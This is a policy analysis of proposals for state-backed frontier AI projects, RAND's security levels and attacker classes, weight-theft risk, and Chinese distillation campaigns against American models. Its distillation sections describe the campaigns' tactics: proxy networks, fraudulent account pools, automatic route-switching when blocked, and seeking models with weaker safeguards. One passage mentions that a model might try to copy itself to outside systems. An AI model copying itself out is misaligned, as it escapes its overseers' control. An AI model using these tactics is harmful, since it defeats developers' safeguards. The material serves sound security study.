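# State-level security and state-scale investment for frontier AI projects

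## The argument that frontier AI needs a state behind it

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. In the United States, private companies build these models with investors' money and little government oversight. Since 2024, several analysts and a commission that advises Congress have argued that this arrangement cannot last. Between them, they argue that foreign intelligence services will try to steal or sabotage the technology, that companies cannot stop the most capable of these services on their own, and that the cost is outgrowing what private investors will fund. If they are right, governments would need national AI projects, which are efforts to build advanced AI that a state runs, funds or protects as a national goal. These include government-run projects, in which a state body makes the decisions whoever employs the staff, and state-backed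 private projects, in which a company stays in charge and the state contributes money, protection, sites or purchase orders.

### What a frontier project consists of

A frontier project needs researchers and engineers, the code they write, a very large body of training data, specialized chips, and data centers to house, power and cool the chips. During training, the chips repeatedly run the data through the model while the code adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies the trained weights can run the model without the limits its owner set.

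Some of these parts are much easier to copy than others. Chips and data centers are physical objects, so an attacker can damage them but can't download them, though a rival can buy or build its own. A rival can also hire away researchers, who take what they know with them. Training data is often not very secret, because developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, as the research organization RAND (2024) pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights*.

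A frontier model's weights are a file. The file runs to terabytes, so its theft is easier to notice than the theft of a short document. RAND concentrated on weights because they combine the results of everything used to make them: data, improvements in method, and compute (the chips and processing power used to train and run models). For GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, RAND cited an estimate of thousands of GPU-years, where one GPU-year is a single processor running for a year. Anyone reproducing the weights from scratch has to assemble all of that again. A thief who has the file needs only enough compute to run it and the model's architecture (its structure before training), which the thief might be able to infer from the file.

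Knowledge is harder to define. An algorithmic insight is a technique or design idea that makes AI systems markedly better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), RAND's follow-up to the weights study, includes model designs, ways of cleaning data, methods for improving a model after its main training, and ways to reduce the cost of running it. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, while others fit into a few sentences that a researcher could give away in casual conversation. They can be very valuable. According to figures the study cites, better algorithms halved the compute a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

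Stolen weights are useful at once, since the thief can run the model, adapt it and extract value without doing any research. A stolen insight helps a thief build models, and it can carry over from one generation to the next, but only someone with the chips, data and engineers can apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. A rival who had stolen the method before its publication would not have gained a working model, but would have had an advantage in every model it trained afterwards. So a state with large data centers of its own might prefer the insight, while a group without them would have more use for the weights.

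### Where the argument came from

The idea of a government project had circulated in Silicon Valley for years before Leopold Aschenbrenner brought it to a wide audience. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He had written an internal memo criticizing the company's security, and OpenAI later fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. On June 4, 2024, he released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. *Lock Down the Labs* argues that AI labs need better protection against theft, and *IV. The Project* argues that a government project is needed.

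That conclusion is a forecast of what Washington will do once officials understand what the companies are building, and Aschenbrenner was explicit that his main claim was descriptive, whether or not anyone liked the outcome. He expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that performs at least as well as people across all cognitive tasks. He expected superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, to follow soon after. He compared the government's response to the spring of 2020, when the United States went from complacency about COVID to shutdowns and trillions of dollars in emergency spending within weeks. The essay elsewhere widens the date range to "late 26/27/28", and the forecast depends on other predictions about AI revenues, the automation of office work and the political mood in Washington. Within two months,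 Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the timeline to AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner also had money in the field, as Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

The project Aschenbrenner described is less of a government takeover than its reputation suggests. The leading companies would merge, more or less voluntarily. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. But the researchers would not have to become government employees. Aschenbrenner thought the companies might work with the government as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work with the Pentagon, or that cloud providers, AI companies and the government might form a joint venture. He noted that this would give private companies an unusually large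 role by the standards of weapons of mass destruction, since companies make components for nuclear weapons but may not possess a finished one.

Five months later an official body asked for something similar. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) appeared on November 19, to report on the security implications of trade with China. Its 12 members voted unanimously for the report, and the first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, after the American program that built the atomic bomb. The Commission named two measures in particular:

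- broad authority for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts, with money attached, with leading AI, cloud and data center companies
- a "DX Rating" for goods that AI development needs, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before all others

Both measures work through private companies, and neither deals with theft. The Commission did not say how much the program would cost, and Digital Watch noted in *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* that there was no specific funding plan.

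In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, addressed a memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, on winning the AGI competition with China. The memo also invokes the Manhattan Project, but proposes several "moonshot" programs in parallel, on the grounds that AGI is not purely a contest of hardware and that more than one attempt is affordable. One of them would be a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington, led by a general officer and modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the federal COVID vaccine program. A national infrastructure bank would offer loans, guarantees and equity to attract private capital and reduce the burden on the federal budget. The memo calls for mandatory cybersecurity standards and rules for protecting weights. It lists "The Nationalization Issue" as something for the government to clarify, but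 does not propose an answer.

The most detailed of the four proposals came in April 2025 from Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) drew on a year of work and more than 100 interviews with AI researchers, intelligence professionals, former special forces operators, data center builders and others. Harris and Harris concluded that foreign intelligence services, China's above all, had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. They argued that the project should therefore secure its research before pushing toward superintelligence, because if China can take whatever American companies discover, faster American research also speeds up China's. They wanted new data centers designed for security from the start, and an offensive counterintelligence arm to disrupt rival projects abroad.

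Harris and Harris recommended that a public-private partnership run the project. If a single department were to oversee it, they thought it would probably have to be the Department of Energy. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists they spoke to, some of them in government, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day. Under their proposal, the government would supervise at a high level and closely monitor security, control over the AI systems and the chain of command. Investors would continue to pay for more capable models and would receive returns from whatever the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

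Officials have since come to use the Manhattan Project comparison routinely. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) includes his remark among its examples in arguing that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The comparison also obscures a difference between the proposals, since the Commission wanted contracts and priority orders for speed, while Harris and Harris wanted security before speed.

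### The argument in five premises

None of the four documents lays out the whole argument in order, and they lean on different parts of it. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Frontier AI matters enough for states to try to steal or sabotage it.
2. Stopping the most capable states takes protection far beyond what companies now practice.
3. Some of that protection only a government can give.
4. The investment that frontier AI requires exceeds what private actors can or will make.
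5. So a government must either run the project or back it.

Premise 1 requires only that some capable state thinks AGI is worth a serious operation, even if AGI is distant or impossible. Kannegieter's doubts about 2027 therefore apply more to Aschenbrenner's forecast than to this premise, although a state that shared those doubts would presumably try less hard. Premise 2 compares attackers' abilities with companies' security practices. RAND's 2024 study defines five levels of protection for this comparison, and Harris and Harris hold that superintelligence would need the highest.

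Premise 3 applies to only some strong security measures, because companies could adopt many others if they accepted the expense or inconvenience. Aschenbrenner concedes this, citing trading firms that keep secrets a competitor could absorb in an hour's conversation. But he thinks companies cannot give themselves the legal authority to vet employees intensively and threaten them with prison for leaks, or the experience that agencies such as the National Security Agency have in dealing with other states' spies. He writes that protection against a determined China is possible only with government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more cautious, at least about insights. They say some measures at the top levels might not be achievable without government assistance.

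Premise 4 combines two claims. The first is that private actors *cannot* pay because the sums are too large, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner's trillions from Congress imply. The second is that they *will not* pay because others get the benefit. For example, security precautions that slow a company by 10 percent may make it lose the race against its competitors, even if the country would gladly accept the delay to keep its own lead. Harris and Harris accept the second claim for security and oversight, and come close to denying the first for AI development itself. They note that the largest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending, and that the government would find it hard to pay for the whole thing.

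Premises 3 and 4 are independent of each other. Even with unlimited money from investors, a company could not grant security clearances or prosecute spies, so premise 3 could hold if premise 4 were false. Similarly, if no foreign state took any interest in AI, there would be no need for state-level security, but a large enough cluster might still cost more than private investors would risk, so premise 4 could still hold. The two are connected in practice because heavy security raises costs, but evidence against one does not count against the other. If only premise 3 is true, a government has to protect frontier projects but can leave the financing to the market, while if only premise 4 is true, it has to provide funding but has no special reason to provide security. Aschenbrenner thought that "security alone is sufficient to necessitate the government project".

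Even if both premises are true, they do not settle which half of premise 5 follows. A government can vet a company's staff and guard its buildings while the company's managers still decide what to build, as with the military contractors Aschenbrenner mentions. Congress could likewise spend the money on a state laboratory, or pass it to companies through the Commission's contracts or the Special Competitive Studies Project's loans. People who agree about the danger disagree about the remedy. During an earlier investigation by Harris and Harris, a researcher at an AI company privately urged one of them to recommend nationalization, but they proposed a partnership. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, treats government control as a spectrum, with a single project under direct state control at its far end. Ackerman (2026) argued for public ownership in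 *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, while Adam Thierer argued against state control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The argument for a government-run project needs, in addition to the five premises, a premise about who should be in command. Aschenbrenner's is that superintelligence will be, at least at first, the most powerful of weapons, and that no chief executive should have sole command of it any more than of the nuclear arsenal. This premise is about legitimate authority, so it would apply equally to a company with perfect security and all the money it needed.

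## What state attackers can do, and the five levels of protection

A state's hackers may spend a few weeks on a company or several years and a billion dollars, and a defense that stops the first kind of attack may be useless against the second. Most people who argue about premise 2 therefore use the scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). It has five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (for operational capacity), and five levels of protection, SL1 to SL5 (for security level). Each level corresponds to the attacker class of the same number. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights and kept the same attacker classes.

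### How RAND drew up the scale

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security, and four others used to work at such companies. Six were information security specialists in the national security parts of government, six came from the security industry, and two specialized in insider threats. The team also cited several hundred written sources, including academic papers, government documents, commercial security reports and press coverage.

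They compiled a list of 38 attack vectors from this material. An attack vector is a method that brings an attacker closer to copying the weights. The methods fall into nine families. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, misusing credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and going around that system. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, access to isolated networks and private communications, physical intrusion, compromise of suppliers, and human intelligence, which means getting people to help.

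Before adding a method, the team looked for evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system, and they found it for the vast majority. They added the others based on expert opinion. Several are AI-specific attacks that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely. A few are advanced methods with no public evidence of use, which the team included because more than one expert testified that states had used them. Readers can't check that testimony, but omitting these methods would have biased the list toward the methods of attackers who get caught.

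### The five classes of attacker

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Other resources | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers, or capable groups pursuing low-priority targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's existing access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees |
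| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

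The classes mark thresholds on a continuum, and each includes all the abilities of the ones before it. OC3 awkwardly combines criminal groups with insiders, who may have little money or hacking skill but start with access that a criminal group would have to gain. Nevo and colleagues group them because defending against either costs about the same.

OC4 and OC5 both describe state attackers. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, explained the difference in the podcast episode *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). OC4 operations are the best most countries can manage, but the few most capable countries run them routinely and can carry out more than 100 a year. What people usually call state-sponsored hacking is OC4, and exposure doesn't hurt the state very much. Nevo compared OC4 to a country's army and OC5 to its special operations units. At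 their maximum budgets of $10 million and $1 billion, 100 OC4 operations cost as much as one OC5 operation. A company that interests a great power should expect OC4 attacks, but it has to fear OC5 only if it is among that power's handful of most wanted targets. Frontier AI companies may or may not be among those targets already.

States can do a lot even short of that. Nevo's example was the SolarWinds attack, which investigators attribute to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers hid a back door in the updates of a widely used software product, and about 18,000 organizations installed it. The attackers then chose more than 200 of these organizations for closer attention, including Microsoft, NATO and the Pentagon, and directed each intrusion by hand. They were inside for about 14 months before anyone noticed.

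States also have unusual supplies of zero-days, software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about. Chinese rules oblige researchers and organizations with a presence in China to report the flaws they find to the government, which, according to Nevo, hands them to its hacking agencies. A capable attacker can also find zero-days by breaking into the channels researchers use to warn manufacturers. Defenders normally rely on several layers of protection so that one flaw isn't enough to break in, but an attacker with 50 or 100 zero-days may have one for every layer.

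Intelligence agencies may even know of kinds of attack that nobody outside them has thought of. Nevo cited differential cryptanalysis, a technique that breaks most of the encryption methods that preceded it. The public learned of it in the late 1980s. IBM later disclosed that it had known of the technique since the mid-1970s and had discussed it with the National Security Agency.

### How the scores work

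For each method and each class of attacker, the experts estimated the chance of success on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent. The imagined target was an average technology company with only SL1 protection, plus any specific defense the method is meant to defeat. An attack counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. The experts commented on draft scores and argued over some of them in workshops. Nevo and colleagues then settled on a rounded "center of mass" of the views, ignoring any opinions that known cases contradicted.

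The scores for human intelligence show how steeply ability can rise:

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and willing cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Leverage over the organization | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access that the organization approves | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

A criminal group has a good chance of bribing or blackmailing someone at an ordinary company, but it will probably fail to get its own agent hired. A state can get an agent hired about half the time in a routine operation, and more than 80 percent of the time if the company is a top priority. Even careful hiring leaves a substantial risk of theft by employees. Nevo asked listeners to imagine a chief executive who gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98 percent sure that each one won't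 steal them. If the employees' decisions are independent, the chance that none of them steals the weights is a little over a third.

Six of the 38 methods in the complete table gain two points between OC4 and OC5: the last three in the table above, getting into air-gapped networks (which have no connection to the outside world), evading physical access controls, and armed break-ins. None of the ordinary hacking methods gains more than one point, partly because routine state operations already score 4 or 5 on many of them. By these estimates, a top-priority operation differs from a routine one mainly in what it can do through people and physical access.

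Each score is for a single operation, and an attacker who tries repeatedly has a higher chance of success. Ten independent attempts, each with a 20 percent chance of success, have an 89 percent chance of producing at least one success.

### The five levels of protection

Nevo and colleagues used the scores to place each defense in the lowest level whose matching attacker class scores above 1 on the method it defends against. Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, for example, and SL3 introduces a program against insider threats. Leverage over the organization first scores above 1 at OC4, and SL4 adds investor vetting. The team then revised the lists with the experts. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

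- SL1 is for amateurs. It consists of things any modern company can buy or switch on, such as a cloud provider's data centers, multifactor authentication, software updates and limits on who can open sensitive files.
- SL2 is for opportunistic professionals. It adds good industry practice across the whole organization, keeps weights on servers and off personal devices, tracks the copies, and brings in outside reviewers. It does not deal with insiders.
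- SL3 is for criminal groups and insiders. It assumes that the attacker has already got past the outer defenses, so it cuts the number of people who can reach the weights and lets them in only through software that makes copying hard. It requires two independent layers of security.
- SL4 is for the routine operations of capable states. It moves critical protections from software into hardware, including a physical limit on how fast data can leave, and it requires four independent layers.
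- SL5 is for those states' top priorities. Except for the copies that serve users, the weights stay on a completely isolated network, and nobody gets near them unsupervised. The protection has to match what the United States requires for its most sensitive intelligence, and there are eight independent layers.

The definitions are more hedged at higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its attackers. So a company could take every measure on the SL5 list and still have its weights stolen without contradicting the definition.

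### Whether anyone can reach the top levels

RAND (2024) wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and that implementing every measure on its SL5 list would probably take help from the national security community. The main obstacle is that a model with customers has to be reachable over the internet, and no combination of standard products and practices can defend such a system against a determined and capable state. The missing measures mostly need engineering work, because RAND left out anything that depended on new research or on methods that might not work at all. One missing measure is a sealed device that holds the weights and answers queries without ever releasing them.

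RAND suggested that developing and installing the critical measures might take five years, until 2029, and doubted that this would happen unless someone requested the work. But most of the urgent steps, such as gathering all copies of the model weights in a few monitored places and reducing the number of people with access, seemed feasible within about a year.

SL4 came with no comparable warning, but it is still difficult to achieve. It means large sacrifices in convenience and productivity, and may require companies to change how they set up data centers. It also relies on confidential computing, which protects data even while a processor is using it and was not ready for production in mid-2024.

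In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) also said that SL5, unlike the levels below it, requires industry and government to work together. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028. That is a year earlier than RAND's estimate implies, and Thiergart thought the necessary infrastructure work had to happen within one or two years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since laid out a first set of SL5 requirements for data centers.

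### How far to trust the scale

The experts agreed most about OC1 to OC3, the attackers who matter least to premise 2, and about the measures for SL1 and SL2. They disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought that SL3 would keep out every attacker in the world, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo rejected both positions in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris. Known breaches refute the first, and the second overlooks secrets that states wanted but never got. The remaining range is still very wide, so a rounded average from the middle of it looks more exact than it is. Most experts also commented on only a minority of the methods. Even the number of methods feasible only for states is uncertain. Nevo and colleagues give it as eight in one chapter and about a dozen in the summary, while their scores yield nine.

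RAND expected that if the scores were wrong, they were too low. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Outsiders cannot confirm this, but the most skilled attackers are probably not the ones caught most often.

A more serious limitation is that the scores describe attacks on a company at SL1. They are good evidence that states can do almost anything they like to a weakly protected firm, but they don't measure how an OC5 operation would fare against an SL4 or SL5 site. Nobody could have measured that, since no SL5 site for frontier AI existed. The claim that a level stops its matching attacker is the experts' best judgment. Government experience doesn't guarantee a successful defense either, since RAND's list of well-defended organizations that suffered severe breaches includes several American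 intelligence agencies.

The scale also covers only theft. Nevo and colleagues left out the poisoning of training data and other attacks that damage a model or make it unavailable. Thiergart argued that sabotage becomes more tempting as rivals catch up, because a country with an equally good model has less to steal and more to gain from damaging its competitor's work. Once AI systems do much of AI research, a setback of weeks or even days might be impossible to make up, and a subtle attack could waste resources for a long time before anyone detected it. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that sabotage alone is enough to cause a catastrophe. Some SL5 measures would help against sabotage, since a model on an isolated network is harder to tamper with. But a data center can lose its power supply even if its weights are safe from theft, so a high security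 level addresses only part of premise 1, which includes sabotage.

The thief in these scenarios is also foreign and human. Nevo and colleagues warned that companies would find it much harder to protect themselves in countries whose intelligence services spy on domestic targets. Thiergart wanted defenders to treat the AI model itself as an insider that might try to copy itself to outside systems.

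RAND measured attackers in people, months and dollars, but AI changes how much hacking these resources can accomplish. In May 2025, Thiergart reported that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, which people had considered a high bar for a model. Newer models are much more capable than o3. Yet RAND's 2024 scores give a lone professional only a 20 to 40 percent chance of finding and exploiting a zero-day, and RAND did not include this method among the seven, out of 38, that it marked as liable to change very rapidly.

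Those scores are probably out of date, some more than others. A criminal gang with good AI tools may now write and run attacks as well as a state agency did in 2024, which would put its software skills at OC4. AI is less help in getting legal cover, taps on communication networks or agents who can get themselves hired, and these are a large part of what sets the top operations apart. Most likely, SL3 is no longer enough against criminals, while only a few states can mount OC5 operations. Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

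### The dispute over "state-proof" security

Some people with experience in the field think the top of the scale describes something that can't exist. One commenter on *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, a LessWrong essay written in reaction to o3, wrote that AI capable of speeding up AI research tenfold would call for "state proof security (SL5)". Another, who had worked in formal security, replied that fully state-proof security is "not a thing".

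The first commenter then defined a system as state-proof if even one of China's top three cyberattack efforts of the year would have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. RAND's SL5 was roughly equivalent. The commenter thought that companies might soon need something stronger, because a state could make an unprecedented effort once it saw what was at stake.

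The second commenter still thought it unreasonable to expect such protection for a file that people are using. The commenter argued that RAND's measures wouldn't work, because they don't address a number of standard spying techniques, and that nobody would adopt them anyway, because the isolation and supply chain requirements alone would deter companies. In this commenter's experience, organizations that hear what real security requires tend to refuse, install something much weaker and call it equivalent. The commenter thought that good enough security would practically shut a company down and leave the field to less careful rivals, so it would be better to prepare for what happens after a theft.

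The second part of the objection, about what companies will do voluntarily, is the stronger one, and the argument for state involvement starts from the same doubt. Neither side had much evidence on whether the measures could work. Nevo's point that some secrets have survived determined spies shows that protection is possible in principle, but few of those secrets can have been in use by millions of customers. The figure of 80 to 90 percent over two years is also the commenter's own, as RAND gave no probability or time period for SL5.

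Still, a planner needs both a probability and a period, and even a success would offer limited protection. If the yearly risk stays constant, an 80 percent chance of holding out for two years falls to 57 percent over five. If five companies have similar models and each has an independent 80 percent chance, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one loses its weights within the two years. This is an argument for having fewer places to defend, whoever runs them. Security short of SL5 can also be worth paying for, as *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues, because it lowers the yearly risk and leaves fewer attackers able to try.

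Two years may be enough to preserve a lead over a rival country, since newer models will have overtaken the stolen one by then. But they do much less to prevent misuse, which worries Nevo more. A model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its maker has released a better one.

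## What has been taken from AI companies, and how well they are protected

By December 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights and, as far as outsiders know, no breach since then has included weights. People have taken trade secrets, used models without authorization and collected enormous quantities of the models' answers.

The absence of known weight thefts is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and RAND's national security experts said that most well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Harris and Harris, who think foreign intelligence services are already inside every leading American AI company, would also expect little or no theft to become public. The absence of known thefts does make it unlikely that someone has stolen a leading model and then published or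 sold it, because other people would probably have recognized the model.

### Known thefts and breaches

In the best-documented theft, an employee took hardware and software designs. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over roughly a year, Ding had copied thousands of pages to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The pages covered Google's AI chips and the systems that link them into supercomputers. A conviction for economic espionage requires proof that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would. On RAND's scale, though, Ding was only an OC3 attacker, an insider using access that came with the job.

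Several other incidents exposed information that the companies meant to keep private. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting models that companies use internally, mentions a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In March 2026, Anthropic exposed information twice through its own mistakes. A badly configured publishing system revealed the existence of Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model Anthropic had not yet announced, and the company later exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code.

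The most serious of these incidents came to light in April 2026. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key also worked for Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and shut it off within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors could question the model and keep its answers, but they didn't get the weights. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) thought the main danger was that someone had used those answers to train another model.

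### The distillation campaigns

Distillation is the training of one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. A developer sends a strong "teacher" model many prompts, saves the responses, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The most valuable responses include the reasoning the teacher writes out before its answer, because the student can then also learn how to reach the answer.

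In September 2026, three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued a joint warning titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

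American developers restrict access from China, so the companies went through intermediaries. Some requests went through cloud providers or services that offer many models and hide the user's identity. Others went through a gray market of proxies known as "transfer stations". Teams of developers also shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. When a developer blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. The agencies judged that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and that it made training a frontier model much faster and cheaper. They called DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million figure for training costs misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained this way.

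The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but neither model came out until the second half of 2025. R1 came out in January 2025, so most of the models on the list could only have contributed to later versions. The inconsistent dates don't undermine the claim that DeepSeek distilled American models, but they make it harder to tell how much distillation contributed to R1's original success.

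Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, has actual counts. Anthropic attributed campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese companies. Five of them are also on the agencies' list, and the other two are Xiaomi and SenseTime. It published totals for five companies, over periods of very different lengths:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
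|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

These total about 190 million exchanges, four fifths of them Alibaba's. Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000, the traffic quickly moved to another. MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, and SenseTime bought recorded conversations from data vendors. Some of the traffic was not distillation in the strict sense. Zhipu used many of its exchanges to clean reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build the systems in which it trains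 its own models.

Outsiders can't check these attributions, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The overlap with the agencies' list gives the figures some support, although the agencies may have relied partly on what American developers told them.

### Why better protection for weights doesn't stop distillation

Unlike someone who steals the weights, someone who distills a model gets only an imperfect copy of some of its abilities. They also need a reasonably good model, chips and engineers to begin with, and must repeat the work when the developer releases a better model. But they don't have to break into the company, because it provides the model's answers to anyone who appears to be a legitimate customer. A developer could therefore reach SL5 and still have its models' abilities copied every day by distilling the answers they give users.

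Defenses against distillation apply where customers access the model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on Anthropic's assessment of the dangers of its models, describes several. Anthropic looks for networks of related accounts, asks suspicious customers to prove who they are, and shows summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the original. It tested some of these measures by training models on Claude's responses with and without them. The measures clearly reduced the models' gains on programming and hacking tasks, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defenses as "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get around them.

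Attackers can collect enough data even when a developer blocks nearly all of their requests. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and noticeably improves the student's performance on high-risk tasks. If Anthropic had blocked 99 percent of Alibaba's exchanges, about 1.5 million would still have got through, 150 times that volume. Each developer's protection also depends on other developers' safeguards. Zhipu first tried to collect hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up after the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its researchers switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. It would help if developers, cloud providers and resellers shared intelligence about such campaigns,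 as the three agencies recommended.

The two kinds of loss are more alike in their misuse risks than they appear. Anthropic found that a student model trained on exchanges with a frontier model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when those exchanges contain little about either subject, because better general reasoning helps with both. The frontier model's safeguards don't carry over to the student model.

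### What this means for premise 1

The campaigns are strong evidence that China's leading AI companies badly want the capabilities of American models, but weaker evidence for premise 1, which is about states. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which does not mean that it ordered them.

Part of Anthropic's account is evidence against state direction. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed off Claude's answers as their own models', and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One, from a user Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, contained surveillance data on a person in Chengdu, including footage from cameras outside military sites. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a police case management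 system. An intelligence service running the operation would be very unlikely to send such material to an American company, so this looks more like the work of companies in a hurry.

Distillation also reduces how much a state would gain from stealing weights. As long as a country's companies can obtain much of a model's ability through proxy accounts, its government has less reason to risk a major operation to steal the weights. Anthropic expects this to change as it closes the legitimate and semi-legitimate routes. Stricter identity checks and better defenses against distillation make weight theft more attractive by comparison, so a company that stops distillation through customer accounts should expect more serious attempts to break into its servers.

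The same Anthropic publication has better evidence of how states behave, although the targets were not AI developers. A Russian espionage group used Claude to automate much of its work, from writing malware to sorting stolen email. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the hackers behind the SolarWinds attack. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organizations, many of them Ukrainian. The group stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. A state that does this to a drone supplier would presumably do the same to an AI company if it valued the models as highly.

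Premise 1 has a good deal of indirect support. The Ding verdict shows that someone stole AI secrets to benefit a foreign government, the distillation campaigns show how much rivals value the technology, and the Russian case shows a state stealing militarily useful designs from private firms. However, the public record contains no confirmed state operation against a frontier model's weights.

### How well the companies are protected

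On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. The ratings came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). If these ratings are correct, neither company has the protection RAND thinks necessary against even a routine operation by a capable state.

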